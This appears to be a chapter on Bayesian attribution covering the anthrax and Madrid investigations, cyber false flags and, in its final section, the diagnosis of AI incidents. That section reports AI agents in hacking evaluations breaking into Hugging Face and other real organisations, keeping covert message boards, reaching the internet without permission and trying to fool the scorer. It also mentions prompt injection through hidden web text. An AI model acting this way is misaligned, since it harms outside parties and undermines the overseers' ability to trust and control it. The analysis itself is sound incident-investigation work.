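This time the search was wider. The FBI traced every scientist with access to Ivins's anthrax and cleared all but Ivins, according to the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). But clearing everyone else can leave much doubt about the last person, because each check can miss the culprit. Suppose 100 people had access and were equally likely to be guilty, and each check had a 95% chance of exposing the culprit. If checks on 99 of them found nothing, the probability that the last one did it would be only 17%. The case against Ivins therefore needed evidence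 about Ivins himself, and prosecutors offered some, including his unusual night hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

#### What the science could show

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science at the FBI's request and published its findings in 2011. It agreed that the spores were of the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered them. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where they came from.

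The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. In terms of Bayes' rule, they knew that a match was likely if the spores came from the flask, but had not properly established how likely it was if the spores came from elsewhere.

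The spores in the letters also couldn't have come straight from the flask. Someone would have had to grow more from it, which could have taken from two or three days to several months. The reviewers could not say how much skill this required, so the scientific evidence did little to narrow the list of suspects.

Missing evidence was a problem in this case too. The FBI's instructions were too vague to ensure that all laboratories prepared their samples the same way, which weakened the comparisons. Prosecutors also accused Ivins of submitting a misleading sample that had not come from the flask. The reviewers found the genetic evidence for that accusation weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The absence of the mutations from a sample suggests another source only if samples from the flask would nearly always contain them.

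The reviewers learned late in their work about tests at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples gave inconsistent signs of Ames DNA, but nobody could grow live anthrax from them. The reviewers wanted these results examined more thoroughly.

They did not assess the police evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. He may well have been, but no court tested the case against him. Hatfill's innocence doesn't depend on the flask, because investigators had nothing tying him to the letters.

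### Madrid and ETA

On 11 March 2004, the day of the Madrid train bombings that led to Brandon Mayfield's arrest, the Spanish government wrongly blamed ETA, an armed Basque separatist group. ETA was a reasonable first guess. It had killed more than 800 people over several decades, and police had foiled its plan to bomb a train in Madrid the previous Christmas Eve. Less than two weeks before the attack, they had also stopped an ETA van carrying about half a tonne of explosives towards the capital. But ETA often gave warnings, and its deadliest bombing had killed 21 people, about a ninth of the toll in Madrid.

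Spain also asked the UN Security Council to name ETA in a resolution, according to the U.S. Department of State (2004). The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1530 that day, condemning attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA". The United Nations (2004) recorded that the meeting began at 12:35 p.m. in New York, about 11 hours after the bombs went off, and lasted five minutes.

The evidence was already starting to point away from ETA. Police also found a tape of Quranic recitations in the stolen van that contained the detonators. If such a tape was 20 times as likely to be found after a jihadist attack as after an ETA attack, and those were the only two possibilities, someone who had been 90% sure that ETA was responsible should now have been about 31% sure. That night police examined an unexploded bomb from one of the trains, and its mobile phone led them to a shop in Madrid. On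 13 March they arrested three Moroccans and two Indians, and a video surfaced in which a man claimed responsibility on behalf of al-Qaeda. In 2007 a Spanish court convicted 21 people in connection with the bombings and found no evidence that ETA had taken part.

#### Expectation or political interest?

Spain held a general election on 14 March, three days after the attack. The governing party had taken a hard line against ETA and had supported the unpopular war in Iraq. An ETA attack would probably have helped the party, while a jihadist attack would have reminded voters of the war. The party lost the election, and many Spaniards believed that it had misled them about who the bombers were.

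On the first morning, an honest government with Spain's history would very probably have blamed ETA, and so would a cynical one, so the government's accusation is little evidence of whether it was honest. The Basque regional president and the leader of the Spanish opposition also blamed ETA that morning, although neither had any reason to help the government. Their accusations are more informative, and suggest that expectation alone was enough to produce the first accusation.

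The government's later actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. The interior minister disclosed the tape on the evening of the attack, which an official trying to hide the truth would probably not have done. But he still treated ETA as the main suspect for the next two days, as evidence accumulated against someone else. The request to the Security Council also looks political, since Spanish police didn't need a resolution to investigate ETA. In *Naming and Shaming*, O'Donnell (2006) says the episode raises questions about how far states can manipulate the Council and whether it should require evidence before naming a culprit. Still, a government that was sincerely sure ETA was responsible might have made the same request.

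Expectation and interest are also hard to separate because interest can change what people believe. O'Brien's persuaders gained nothing from Briggs's guilt except an easier argument, yet they read the evidence as more damaging to him. A minister with an election to win could likewise have believed everything he said about ETA, so his sincerity would not show whether politics had influenced him. It would help more to know whether he would have dismissed the same evidence if it had pointed to ETA, but historians can rarely find that out.

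### What it costs to withdraw an accusation

After Resolution 1530, there was new evidence that citizens of other countries were involved, but no definitive conclusion was possible yet, according to a document summarised by the United Nations. The resolution still names ETA. Anyone who compiles a record of attacks from official texts could therefore attribute the Madrid attack to the wrong group, which would distort the base rate for the next investigation.

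People who have publicly committed to an accusation often defend it against new evidence. In 1989 five teenagers confessed to raping a jogger in New York's Central Park. They soon retracted their confessions, but juries convicted them. In 2002 another man confessed, and his DNA matched the semen from the attack, which had always appeared to come from one person. A court overturned the convictions. Linda Fairstein, who had overseen the original prosecution, remained certain that the five were guilty and proposed that the man had finished an attack they had started. O'Brien points out that none of the teenagers' confessions had mentioned the man.

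Fear of losing one's job makes this worse. O'Brien describes a study in which administrators were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they had to justify themselves to a sceptical board.

An agency can reach the same point by cold calculation. Suppose that withdrawing an accusation costs it one unit of embarrassment, and that having others expose a false accusation later costs three. If the accusation is false, there is a 50% chance that the truth will come out. With a probability p that the accusation is true, the expected cost of standing by it is:

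(1 − p) × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 × (1 − p)

This exceeds 1 only when p is below a third. An agency that cared only about embarrassment would therefore stand by an accusation it thought 60% likely to be false. The calculation leaves out the harm to the accused person or country and the fact that the real culprit remains free.

Some reluctance to withdraw an accusation is justified, because allies that imposed sanctions on a government's word would be slower to do so again after a retraction. But that risk is at least as strong a reason to wait for good evidence before accusing anyone.

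Hatfill sued over leaks about the investigation. In June 2008 the government agreed to pay $2.825 million and buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting that it had broken the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs, on Department's Settlement* (2008). The government did not say that he was innocent until six weeks later, in a letter to his lawyer that UPI (2008) reported on 8 August. By then six years had passed since Ashcroft named him, and Ivins, the new suspect, had been dead for ten days.

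## How attackers exploit a defender's suspicions

The Spanish government blamed ETA for the Madrid bombings without any prompting from the bombers. Other attackers consider whom the victim will suspect when deciding whether to attack and what traces to leave. Some plant clues that point to a notorious rival, but an attacker can benefit from a rival's reputation without planting anything.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

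*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to model how attackers exploit a defender's suspicions. The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike at a time. That attacker strikes if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal representing all the available evidence, such as the intruders' servers, targets and code. The signal may also be that everything looks normal. The defender gains from punishing a guilty suspect but loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only against suspects who are likely enough to be guilty.

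The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm means seeing an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were testers working for the party's Michigan branch. A detection failure means missing a real attack, as Iran did for a long time with Stuxnet. A misidentification means suspecting the wrong attacker, as US officials did when they suspected Iraq in Solar Sunrise.

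After signal s, the probability that attacker i is guilty is:

P(i attacked | s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / ( n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ [πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)] )

Here n is the number of potential attackers, γ is the chance that one of them gets an opportunity, and pᵢ is the chance that attacker i takes it. The probability of the signal is πᵢ(s) if i attacked and π₀(s) if nobody did. The formula is Bayes' rule with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by n. Before that multiplication, the numerator is the chance that i attacked and produced the signal, and the denominator is the total chance of the signal.

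With two attackers, A and B, no false alarms and a signal that is equally likely whoever attacked, most of the formula cancels:

P(B attacked | s) = p(B) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If A and B each attack at 20% of their opportunities, the defender suspects each of them with 50% probability after an attack. If A's rate rises to 60%, suspicion of B falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, although B's behavior hasn't changed.

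B now has more reason to attack. Suppose the defender notices every attack and retaliates against each suspect with a probability equal to its suspicion of that suspect. B used to attack only when the benefit exceeded half the harm it would suffer from retaliation, but now it attacks when the benefit exceeds a quarter of that harm. When B attacks more often, A becomes less suspect and has more reason to attack too. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the other, so if both double their attacks, each is as suspect as before.

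The defender in this model knows how often each attacker strikes and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so 25% is the right probability for B. Attackers can therefore exploit a defender's suspicions even if the defender has no bias. Bias gives them more opportunity. For example, a defender who counted the 75% prior for A twice would assign B a probability of only 10%.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the model with real cases, including Russian hackers who posed as North Koreans and used Iranian tools. These cases show attackers benefiting from someone else's reputation. The model's main prediction is that attackers strike more often when they can do this. The cases don't show that Russia did so, and the prediction would be very hard to test.

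### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Some kinds of better evidence help deter attackers. In the model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, and neither does detecting more attacks without getting worse at telling the attackers apart. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute.

In an invented example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, but only half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi, and the rest look Israeli. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after both.

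Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia then starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so an attack that looks Israeli is only 62% likely to be Israeli. Iran stops retaliating after those too, and both countries end up attacking whenever they can.

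More precise evidence can also encourage attacks if the defender was already willing to retaliate without it. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only some North Korean attacks. When an alarm points to a North Korean server and the code is missing, the alarm looks more likely to be false than it would have before the discovery. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate, and in a numerical example North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

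In the model, a defender can be better off missing an attack than noticing it and being too unsure to respond, because attacks that are noticed but go unanswered make it harder to recognise the work of other attackers. This applies only to deterrence. A real victim would rather know about an intruder, if only to remove them, and the model leaves out that benefit. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If they don't, better evidence can only help the defender.

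### Whom to threaten

Baliga and colleagues argue that a government announcing in advance how it will respond to attacks should direct its threats mainly at the most deterrable attackers, rather than at whoever attacks most. The most deterrable attackers are those whose attacks are easy to attribute or who would change their behaviour most in response to a stronger threat.

Suppose attacker A strikes at 60% of its opportunities regardless of threats, while a credible threat would reduce attacker B's rate from 20% to 5%. Threatening A more strongly would achieve nothing, even though A attacks at three times B's rate. "Focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake," Wolitzky says in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*. Baliga and colleagues criticize the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy on the same grounds, because it concentrated on Russia and China.

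The government also should not threaten to retaliate more often after every kind of alarm. In one numerical example, committing in advance raises the chance of retaliation after clear evidence from 50% to 75% and lowers it after ambiguous evidence from 50% to zero. The attacker, who had been striking at every opportunity, then strikes at only a quarter of them. With so few real attacks, an ambiguous alarm is usually false.

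### How imitation weakens a clue

An attacker who imitates a rival does more damage to attribution, because imitation makes the evidence itself less reliable. Suppose a marker, such as an unusual way of deleting files, appears in 80% of A's attacks and 2% of B's, giving a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of A. If A and B were equally likely culprits beforehand, an investigator who finds the marker should be 98% sure of A.

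B starts planting the marker in 40% of its attacks. The marker also appears by chance in 2% of the remaining 60%, so it appears in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 41.2%, of B's attacks overall. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.412, or about 1.9.

| How often B imitates A | Share of B's attacks with the marker | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2% | 40 | 98% |
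| 5% of attacks | 6.9% | 11.6 | 92% |
| 10% of attacks | 11.8% | 6.8 | 87% |
| 40% of attacks | 41.2% | 1.9 | 66% |

Even occasional imitation makes the marker much weaker evidence. An investigator who took the ratio of 40 from old cases may not realise that it has changed, and would then be 98% sure of A when they should be 66% sure.

The best actor to imitate is one the defender already suspects. Baliga and colleagues examine a version of their model in which one attacker can pose as others. They find that, other things being equal, it prefers to imitate rivals who attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a clue pointing to such a rival is more convincing. Investigators who publish a reliable way of recognising one attacker therefore also give others a reason to imitate it.

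### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, hackers released a program that wiped files and disabled computers. It affected thousands of machines belonging to the organisers and a technology supplier, according to a 2020 US Department of Justice indictment. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer.

Later that month, Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the clues pointed to several countries. The program looked for a file whose name resembled those in a bank theft by North Korea's Lazarus Group. When it wiped large files, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes, as a Lazarus program did. It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, and it generated encryption keys in a way that researchers had seen only from APT10, another Chinese group. It also stole passwords and spread in much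 the same way as NotPetya, a destructive program that Britain had just attributed to Russia.

Most of this evidence was weak. Descriptions of the Lazarus file names and wiping method were public, so anyone could have copied them. The code shared with APT3 came from Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that anyone can download. Talos concluded that the software alone was not enough to identify the culprit.

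The Russian security company Kaspersky had found a much stronger clue in the malware's Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program, listing the tools that built it. Security Affairs reported that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component exactly matched the one in known Lazarus files and matched no other file that Kaspersky knew of. On its face, this nearly proved that North Korea was responsible.

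Kaspersky then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper that had a genuine header and was apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun. Its researchers had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February but held back from naming the group because the match seemed "too good to be true".

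The forged header was evidence that North Korea was not responsible, because Lazarus had little reason to forge its own signature. It was much weaker evidence of who carried out the attack, since anyone with an old Lazarus file could have copied the header. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the program's origin an open question, though it noted that a Russian-speaking group had used some of the same methods before.

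In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack. The indictment accuses the hackers of studying Lazarus programs in the months beforehand to imitate them. Russia also had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) notes that the charges are only accusations. But Britain's cybersecurity agency judged it at least 95% likely that the GRU was responsible, according to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020).

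### Turla and the Iranian tools

The hacking group Turla, which researchers widely associate with Russia, left even more convincing traces of another country because it used real Iranian tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned in 2017 and 2018 that Turla was spying with two programs called Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, the NCSC and the US National Security Agency announced in a joint advisory that both programs were very likely Iranian and that Turla had almost certainly obtained them without the knowledge of the people behind them (NSA, 2019).

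Several pieces of evidence led to this conclusion. On some victims' computers, someone using an internet address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a program, and an address associated with Turla had later connected to it. That order would also fit two groups working together, but a partner would presumably have had a list of where the Iranian back doors were. A log that investigators recovered from one victim showed Turla searching for them, scanning more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door and marking possible finds "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's own computers and copied files, lists of victims and records of what the operators typed.

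The security company Symantec had already seen part of this operation from the victim's side. According to its report *Waterbug*, an Iranian group called Crambus entered a Middle Eastern organisation's network by November 2017. A Turla tool appeared on one of the organisation's computers on 11 January 2018. The next day, the same computer downloaded a modified version of Mimikatz from a server Crambus controlled. Symantec believed this version belonged to Turla because its only other known use was in a 2017 attack, where a known Turla tool had installed it.

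Symantec also relied on the unusual method used to pack the program and disguise its contents. It judged that only Turla used this method, partly because it had seen the same packing on an installer for Neuron, which it regarded as Turla's own program. Four months later the two governments announced that Neuron was very likely Iranian, which weakened that argument. Symantec's conclusion held up because it had other evidence, and because the governments confirmed that Turla had taken over Crambus's control panels. But a mistake about who owns one tool can lead analysts to misattribute the next.

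It isn't clear that Turla was trying to frame Iran. NCSC said that the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims, and Baliga and colleagues describe the operation as an effort to hide its origin. Symantec doubted that the deception was planned, because Turla also used its own servers and recognisable tools on the same network, which would have been careless if it wanted to pass as Iranian. Turla may simply have used Crambus's existing access to get into the network. Investigators could have wrongly blamed Iran even if Turla never intended it, so a misleading trail isn't proof of deliberate deception.

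### TV5Monde

On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist messages on its website and social media accounts. A group calling itself the CyberCaliphate claimed responsibility, so early reports such as *Islamic State hacks French TV station's broadcasts, websites* (2015) blamed people who claimed allegiance to Islamic State. Three months earlier, jihadists had killed 12 people in an attack on the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, so the claim would have surprised few people in France.

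By June, French investigators were looking at APT28, the Russian group, according to DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015). The security company Trend Micro confirmed from technical traces that APT28's malware had been on the network. But it wrote in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* (2015) that it could neither connect that malware to the sabotage nor rule out a connection. This caution was sensible, because two groups can be inside the same network, as Turla and Crambus were.

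FireEye, another security company, was more willing to blame the Russians. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it said that someone had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during working hours in Moscow or St Petersburg. An attacker can fake the keyboard and the hours, but it is harder to fake a set of servers in use against other targets. APT28 was attacking other journalists from the same infrastructure at the time, according to Security Affairs' *The France TV5Monde was almost destroyed by the Russian APT28 group*. APT28 was also unlikely to have partnered with jihadists, since it had previously attacked Islamic extremists, as an article on Packet Storm pointed out.

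*Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) summarises the French cybersecurity agency's reconstruction of the intrusion. The intruder first got into a TV5Monde server on 23 January, created an administrator account on 11 February, and spent weeks collecting passwords from the company's internal wiki and checking that they still worked. On the evening of the attack, the intruder sabotaged video equipment at 19:57 and took over the social media accounts about an hour later. At 21:48 the intruder began erasing the software on network devices, and the screens went black.

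This timeline ties the jihadist messages to a long and careful operation against the broadcasting equipment. That fits state hackers better than a group that mainly wanted publicity, though it doesn't point to Russia in particular. The intruder also left a copy of njRAT, a remote-control program popular with hackers in the Middle East, but never ran it. Suiche calls it a decoy, although the agency was not sure why the intruder left it.

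In 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "CyberCaliphate" among the names associated with the GRU. France formally blamed the GRU for the sabotage of TV5Monde only ten years after it happened, in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The statement gives no evidence about the sabotage, so the public case still rests mostly on earlier disclosures by investigators and security companies.

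### The opposite mistake

After reading about three such cases, an investigator may make the mistake of suspecting a false flag (an operation designed to look like someone else's work) behind every clue. In the marker example, if A and B are equally active and B imitates A in 5% of its attacks, only 6% of the attacks with the marker are imitations. Even if B imitates A in 40% of its attacks, the figure is 33%, so A is still the more likely culprit when the marker appears.

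Nobody knows how often attackers imitate other actors, and famous cases are a poor guide. Successful imitations stay in the record under the wrong name, which makes imitation look rarer than it is. But journalists and researchers find a forged clue much more interesting than an ordinary attack by an ordinary suspect, which makes imitation look more common.

Resemblances between attacks often have innocent explanations too. Talos pointed out that hackers reuse each other's code, just as other programmers do. Olympic Destroyer, for example, contained unused pieces of a publicly available attack program, and Talos could not tell whether its developers had planted them to mislead investigators or had started to build a feature and given up.

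A guilty state can also exploit an investigator who is too quick to suspect a false flag. Baliga and colleagues note that such a state can escape blame by claiming to have been framed. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a large spying network, to China, but acknowledged that another state might have operated from there to mislead them. That was a real possibility, but China could use the same excuse for almost any attack traced to its territory. Baliga and colleagues think that worries about false flags help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate against China.

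Before investigators judge a false flag likely, they should therefore test it like any other explanation, by checking something it predicts. If someone had forged the Lazarus header, it would probably not match the rest of the program, and Kaspersky found that it didn't. Without such a test, "someone framed A" can explain every clue against A, so none of those clues makes framing more likely.

An investigator who dismisses all technical clues because they might be fake has only prior expectations about who is responsible to go on. That would help any attacker who wants the blame to fall on the actor the investigator already suspects.

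## Misalignment, misuse or malfunction: finding the cause of an AI incident

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, without a person approving each step. When an agent breaks into a company's network, a person may have misused it, but there may also be no attacker. The agent may have malfunctioned, which includes failures due to bad instructions or a broken tool, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and operators did not want.

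The cause of an AI incident affects how to respond to it. Misuse is a matter for the police, and a malfunction needs a repair. If the agent is misaligned, fixing the vulnerability it exploited may achieve little, because it can look for another.

### Hard cases for the three categories

Suppose a company tells an agent to pass a difficult programming test, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers to get the answers. Nobody wanted the break-in, so it isn't misuse. The company wanted to measure the agent's skill, and an agent that steals the answers to get a high score is pursuing a different goal. The cause still looks like bad instructions, because the company did tell the agent to pass the test.

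Investigators can ask what the agent would have done with accurate information. For example, its instructions may have wrongly listed every computer it could reach as part of the test. If correcting that mistake would have stopped the attack, the cause was a malfunction. If the agent had already recognised that the computers belonged to an outsider and were off limits, there was no mistake to correct, and misalignment is the better description.

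A web page may contain hidden text telling any agent that reads it to send its user's files to a stranger. This is misuse even though the user did nothing wrong, because whoever planted the text deliberately used the agent to cause harm. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, points out that the agent is then both the target and the instrument of an attack.

Carelessness does not count as misuse under the definition used here. A manager might tell an agent to finish a job "whatever it takes" and find that it has deleted a database. If the agent thought the order permitted deletion, the cause was a bad instruction. If its reasoning shows that it expected the manager to object, the cause looks more like misalignment. The manager may deserve blame in either case.

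The law uses different categories, such as recklessness and intent. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, a former prosecutor says that the US Justice Department could pursue a company that tested its agents recklessly. Another former official doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intentions to the company, because the main hacking statute refers to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". The developer therefore has a large stake in whether investigators find that a person intended the harm, and it often holds most of the evidence.

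Investigators also need to define "misalignment" narrowly. If it covered everything a developer disliked, a delivery app that sent drivers down a flooded road because of a map error would be misaligned, and investigators could not use the label to identify the cause.

### Why behaviour alone rarely decides

An outsider usually sees only what the agent did, and a deleted database looks much the same whatever the cause. Suppose investigators have ruled out misuse, and the deletion is 1.2 times as likely under misalignment as under malfunction. An investigator who starts out 10% sure of misalignment should end up about 12% sure, and one who starts out 70% sure should end up about 74% sure.

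| | First investigator | Second investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 70% |
| After the behaviour (likelihood ratio 1.2) | 12% | 74% |
| After a further test (likelihood ratio 10) | 57% | 97% |

The behaviour barely changes either opinion and leaves the two slightly further apart. The two people could report the same deletion and reach opposite conclusions without either making a reasoning error.

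As a further test, investigators could put the agent back in the same situation but correct any false belief that may have misled it. Suppose a misaligned agent would still do the damage in 50% of reruns and a merely mistaken one in 5%. If the agent does the damage again, the likelihood ratio is 10, and both investigators now think misalignment more likely than not. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.5, and their estimates of the probability of misalignment fall to 7% and 60%. One rerun can't settle the matter in that case, but several might.

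The 10% and the 70% could come from reading different sources. AI incident databases rely largely on news reports and contain few cases that anyone could call misalignment, so someone who knows only the databases will probably start with a low estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Someone who knows only that list will probably start high. Neither source gives a proper base rate, because nobody has counted the ordinary malfunctions at the same companies over the same period.

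### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented case, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Neither company realised the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

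#### How OpenAI read the early signs

OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave weeks earlier. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

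That decision is understandable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing was likely whether or not anything had gone wrong. The message board was a better clue because the test did not require one.

On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software store and put it out of service. This time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause, revoked their credentials, fixed the flaw they had used and reported the flaw to the store's maker. The company believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had set up a new message board by a different method.

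OpenAI therefore had the right culprit for the outage, but it is less clear how it explained the agents' behavior. WIRED reported that its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now", but he didn't say what the thesis had been. He added that he and his colleagues had not known about the agents' covert communication, although other staff had seen it. Judging by the response, OpenAI treated the outage mainly as a security flaw to repair. If so, it made the mistake of not asking why the agents had been looking for a flaw.

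Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response. Both judgements were made in hindsight, and nobody has published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

#### What Hugging Face assumed

On 16 July Hugging Face correctly announced that it had stopped an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also said that it did not know which model had powered the agents, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model has been tricked into ignoring its safety rules, and anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Either way, Hugging Face assumed that an attacker had got around a model's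 restrictions. It said the incident matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, and reported it to law enforcement.

The notice left out the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards reduced. This was a reasonable omission, since no such case was publicly known. But there was a clue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of anything a human attacker could sell. This clue could not have changed the mind of an investigator who had given a developer's runaway test a prior of zero. But if the behavior was 20 times as likely in such a test as in a criminal attack, an investigator who had started at 2% would have raised the probability to 29%, enough to justify phoning a few AI companies.

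According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, the company had not publicly attributed the attack to a named actor. Neither its notice nor that coverage blamed a foreign state, though states are usually suspected in sophisticated intrusions. Hugging Face was therefore wrong only about the kind of cause, and it had openly said it was unsure about the model.

#### How OpenAI found out

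OpenAI first asked whether it was a victim, contacting Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. (Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, gives the date as 16 July.) At the time, OpenAI knew that its agents had recently taken over one of its own systems during a hacking test, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of agents, but apparently nobody connected the two events.

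On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, but it still saw no sign of a link with Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. An unrelated incident was very unlikely to involve the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

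OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, people at the two companies had treated the same agents as a technical problem, an outside attacker and a possible threat to OpenAI's data.

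#### What the agents were trying to do

Even after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, the explanation of the motive changed. OpenAI first said that the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution to the test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Five weeks later, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published a review of the agents' recorded reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents, that was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts.

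The same reasoning shows that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and carried on. By the test of accurate information, this was misalignment. OpenAI also calls it "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". Its training records also support this conclusion. Agents had sometimes received rewards after tampering with their surroundings, and the tampering became more common during one of the training runs. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary fault to increase with reward.

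Faults in the models' environment also played a part. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also found that when it ran the models with the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its former level. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting, but that doesn't make it a malfunction, because a model can be misaligned even if it misbehaves only in some settings.

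The security researcher Jake Williams instead called the episode a control failure, because a properly sealed test would have contained any model. He was right, but this explains only why the agents succeeded. The training records and the impossible tasks help to explain why they tried. An investigation that has to give the whole incident a single label will leave out one of these explanations.

### What other companies found when they looked

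OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A record compiled from victims' complaints would have shown none of these incidents.

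In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

From the outside, these cases resemble the Hugging Face intrusion, because in each one a model taking a hacking test broke into someone else's computers. But Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact left them connected. The models therefore had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

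The three models in the original incidents reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

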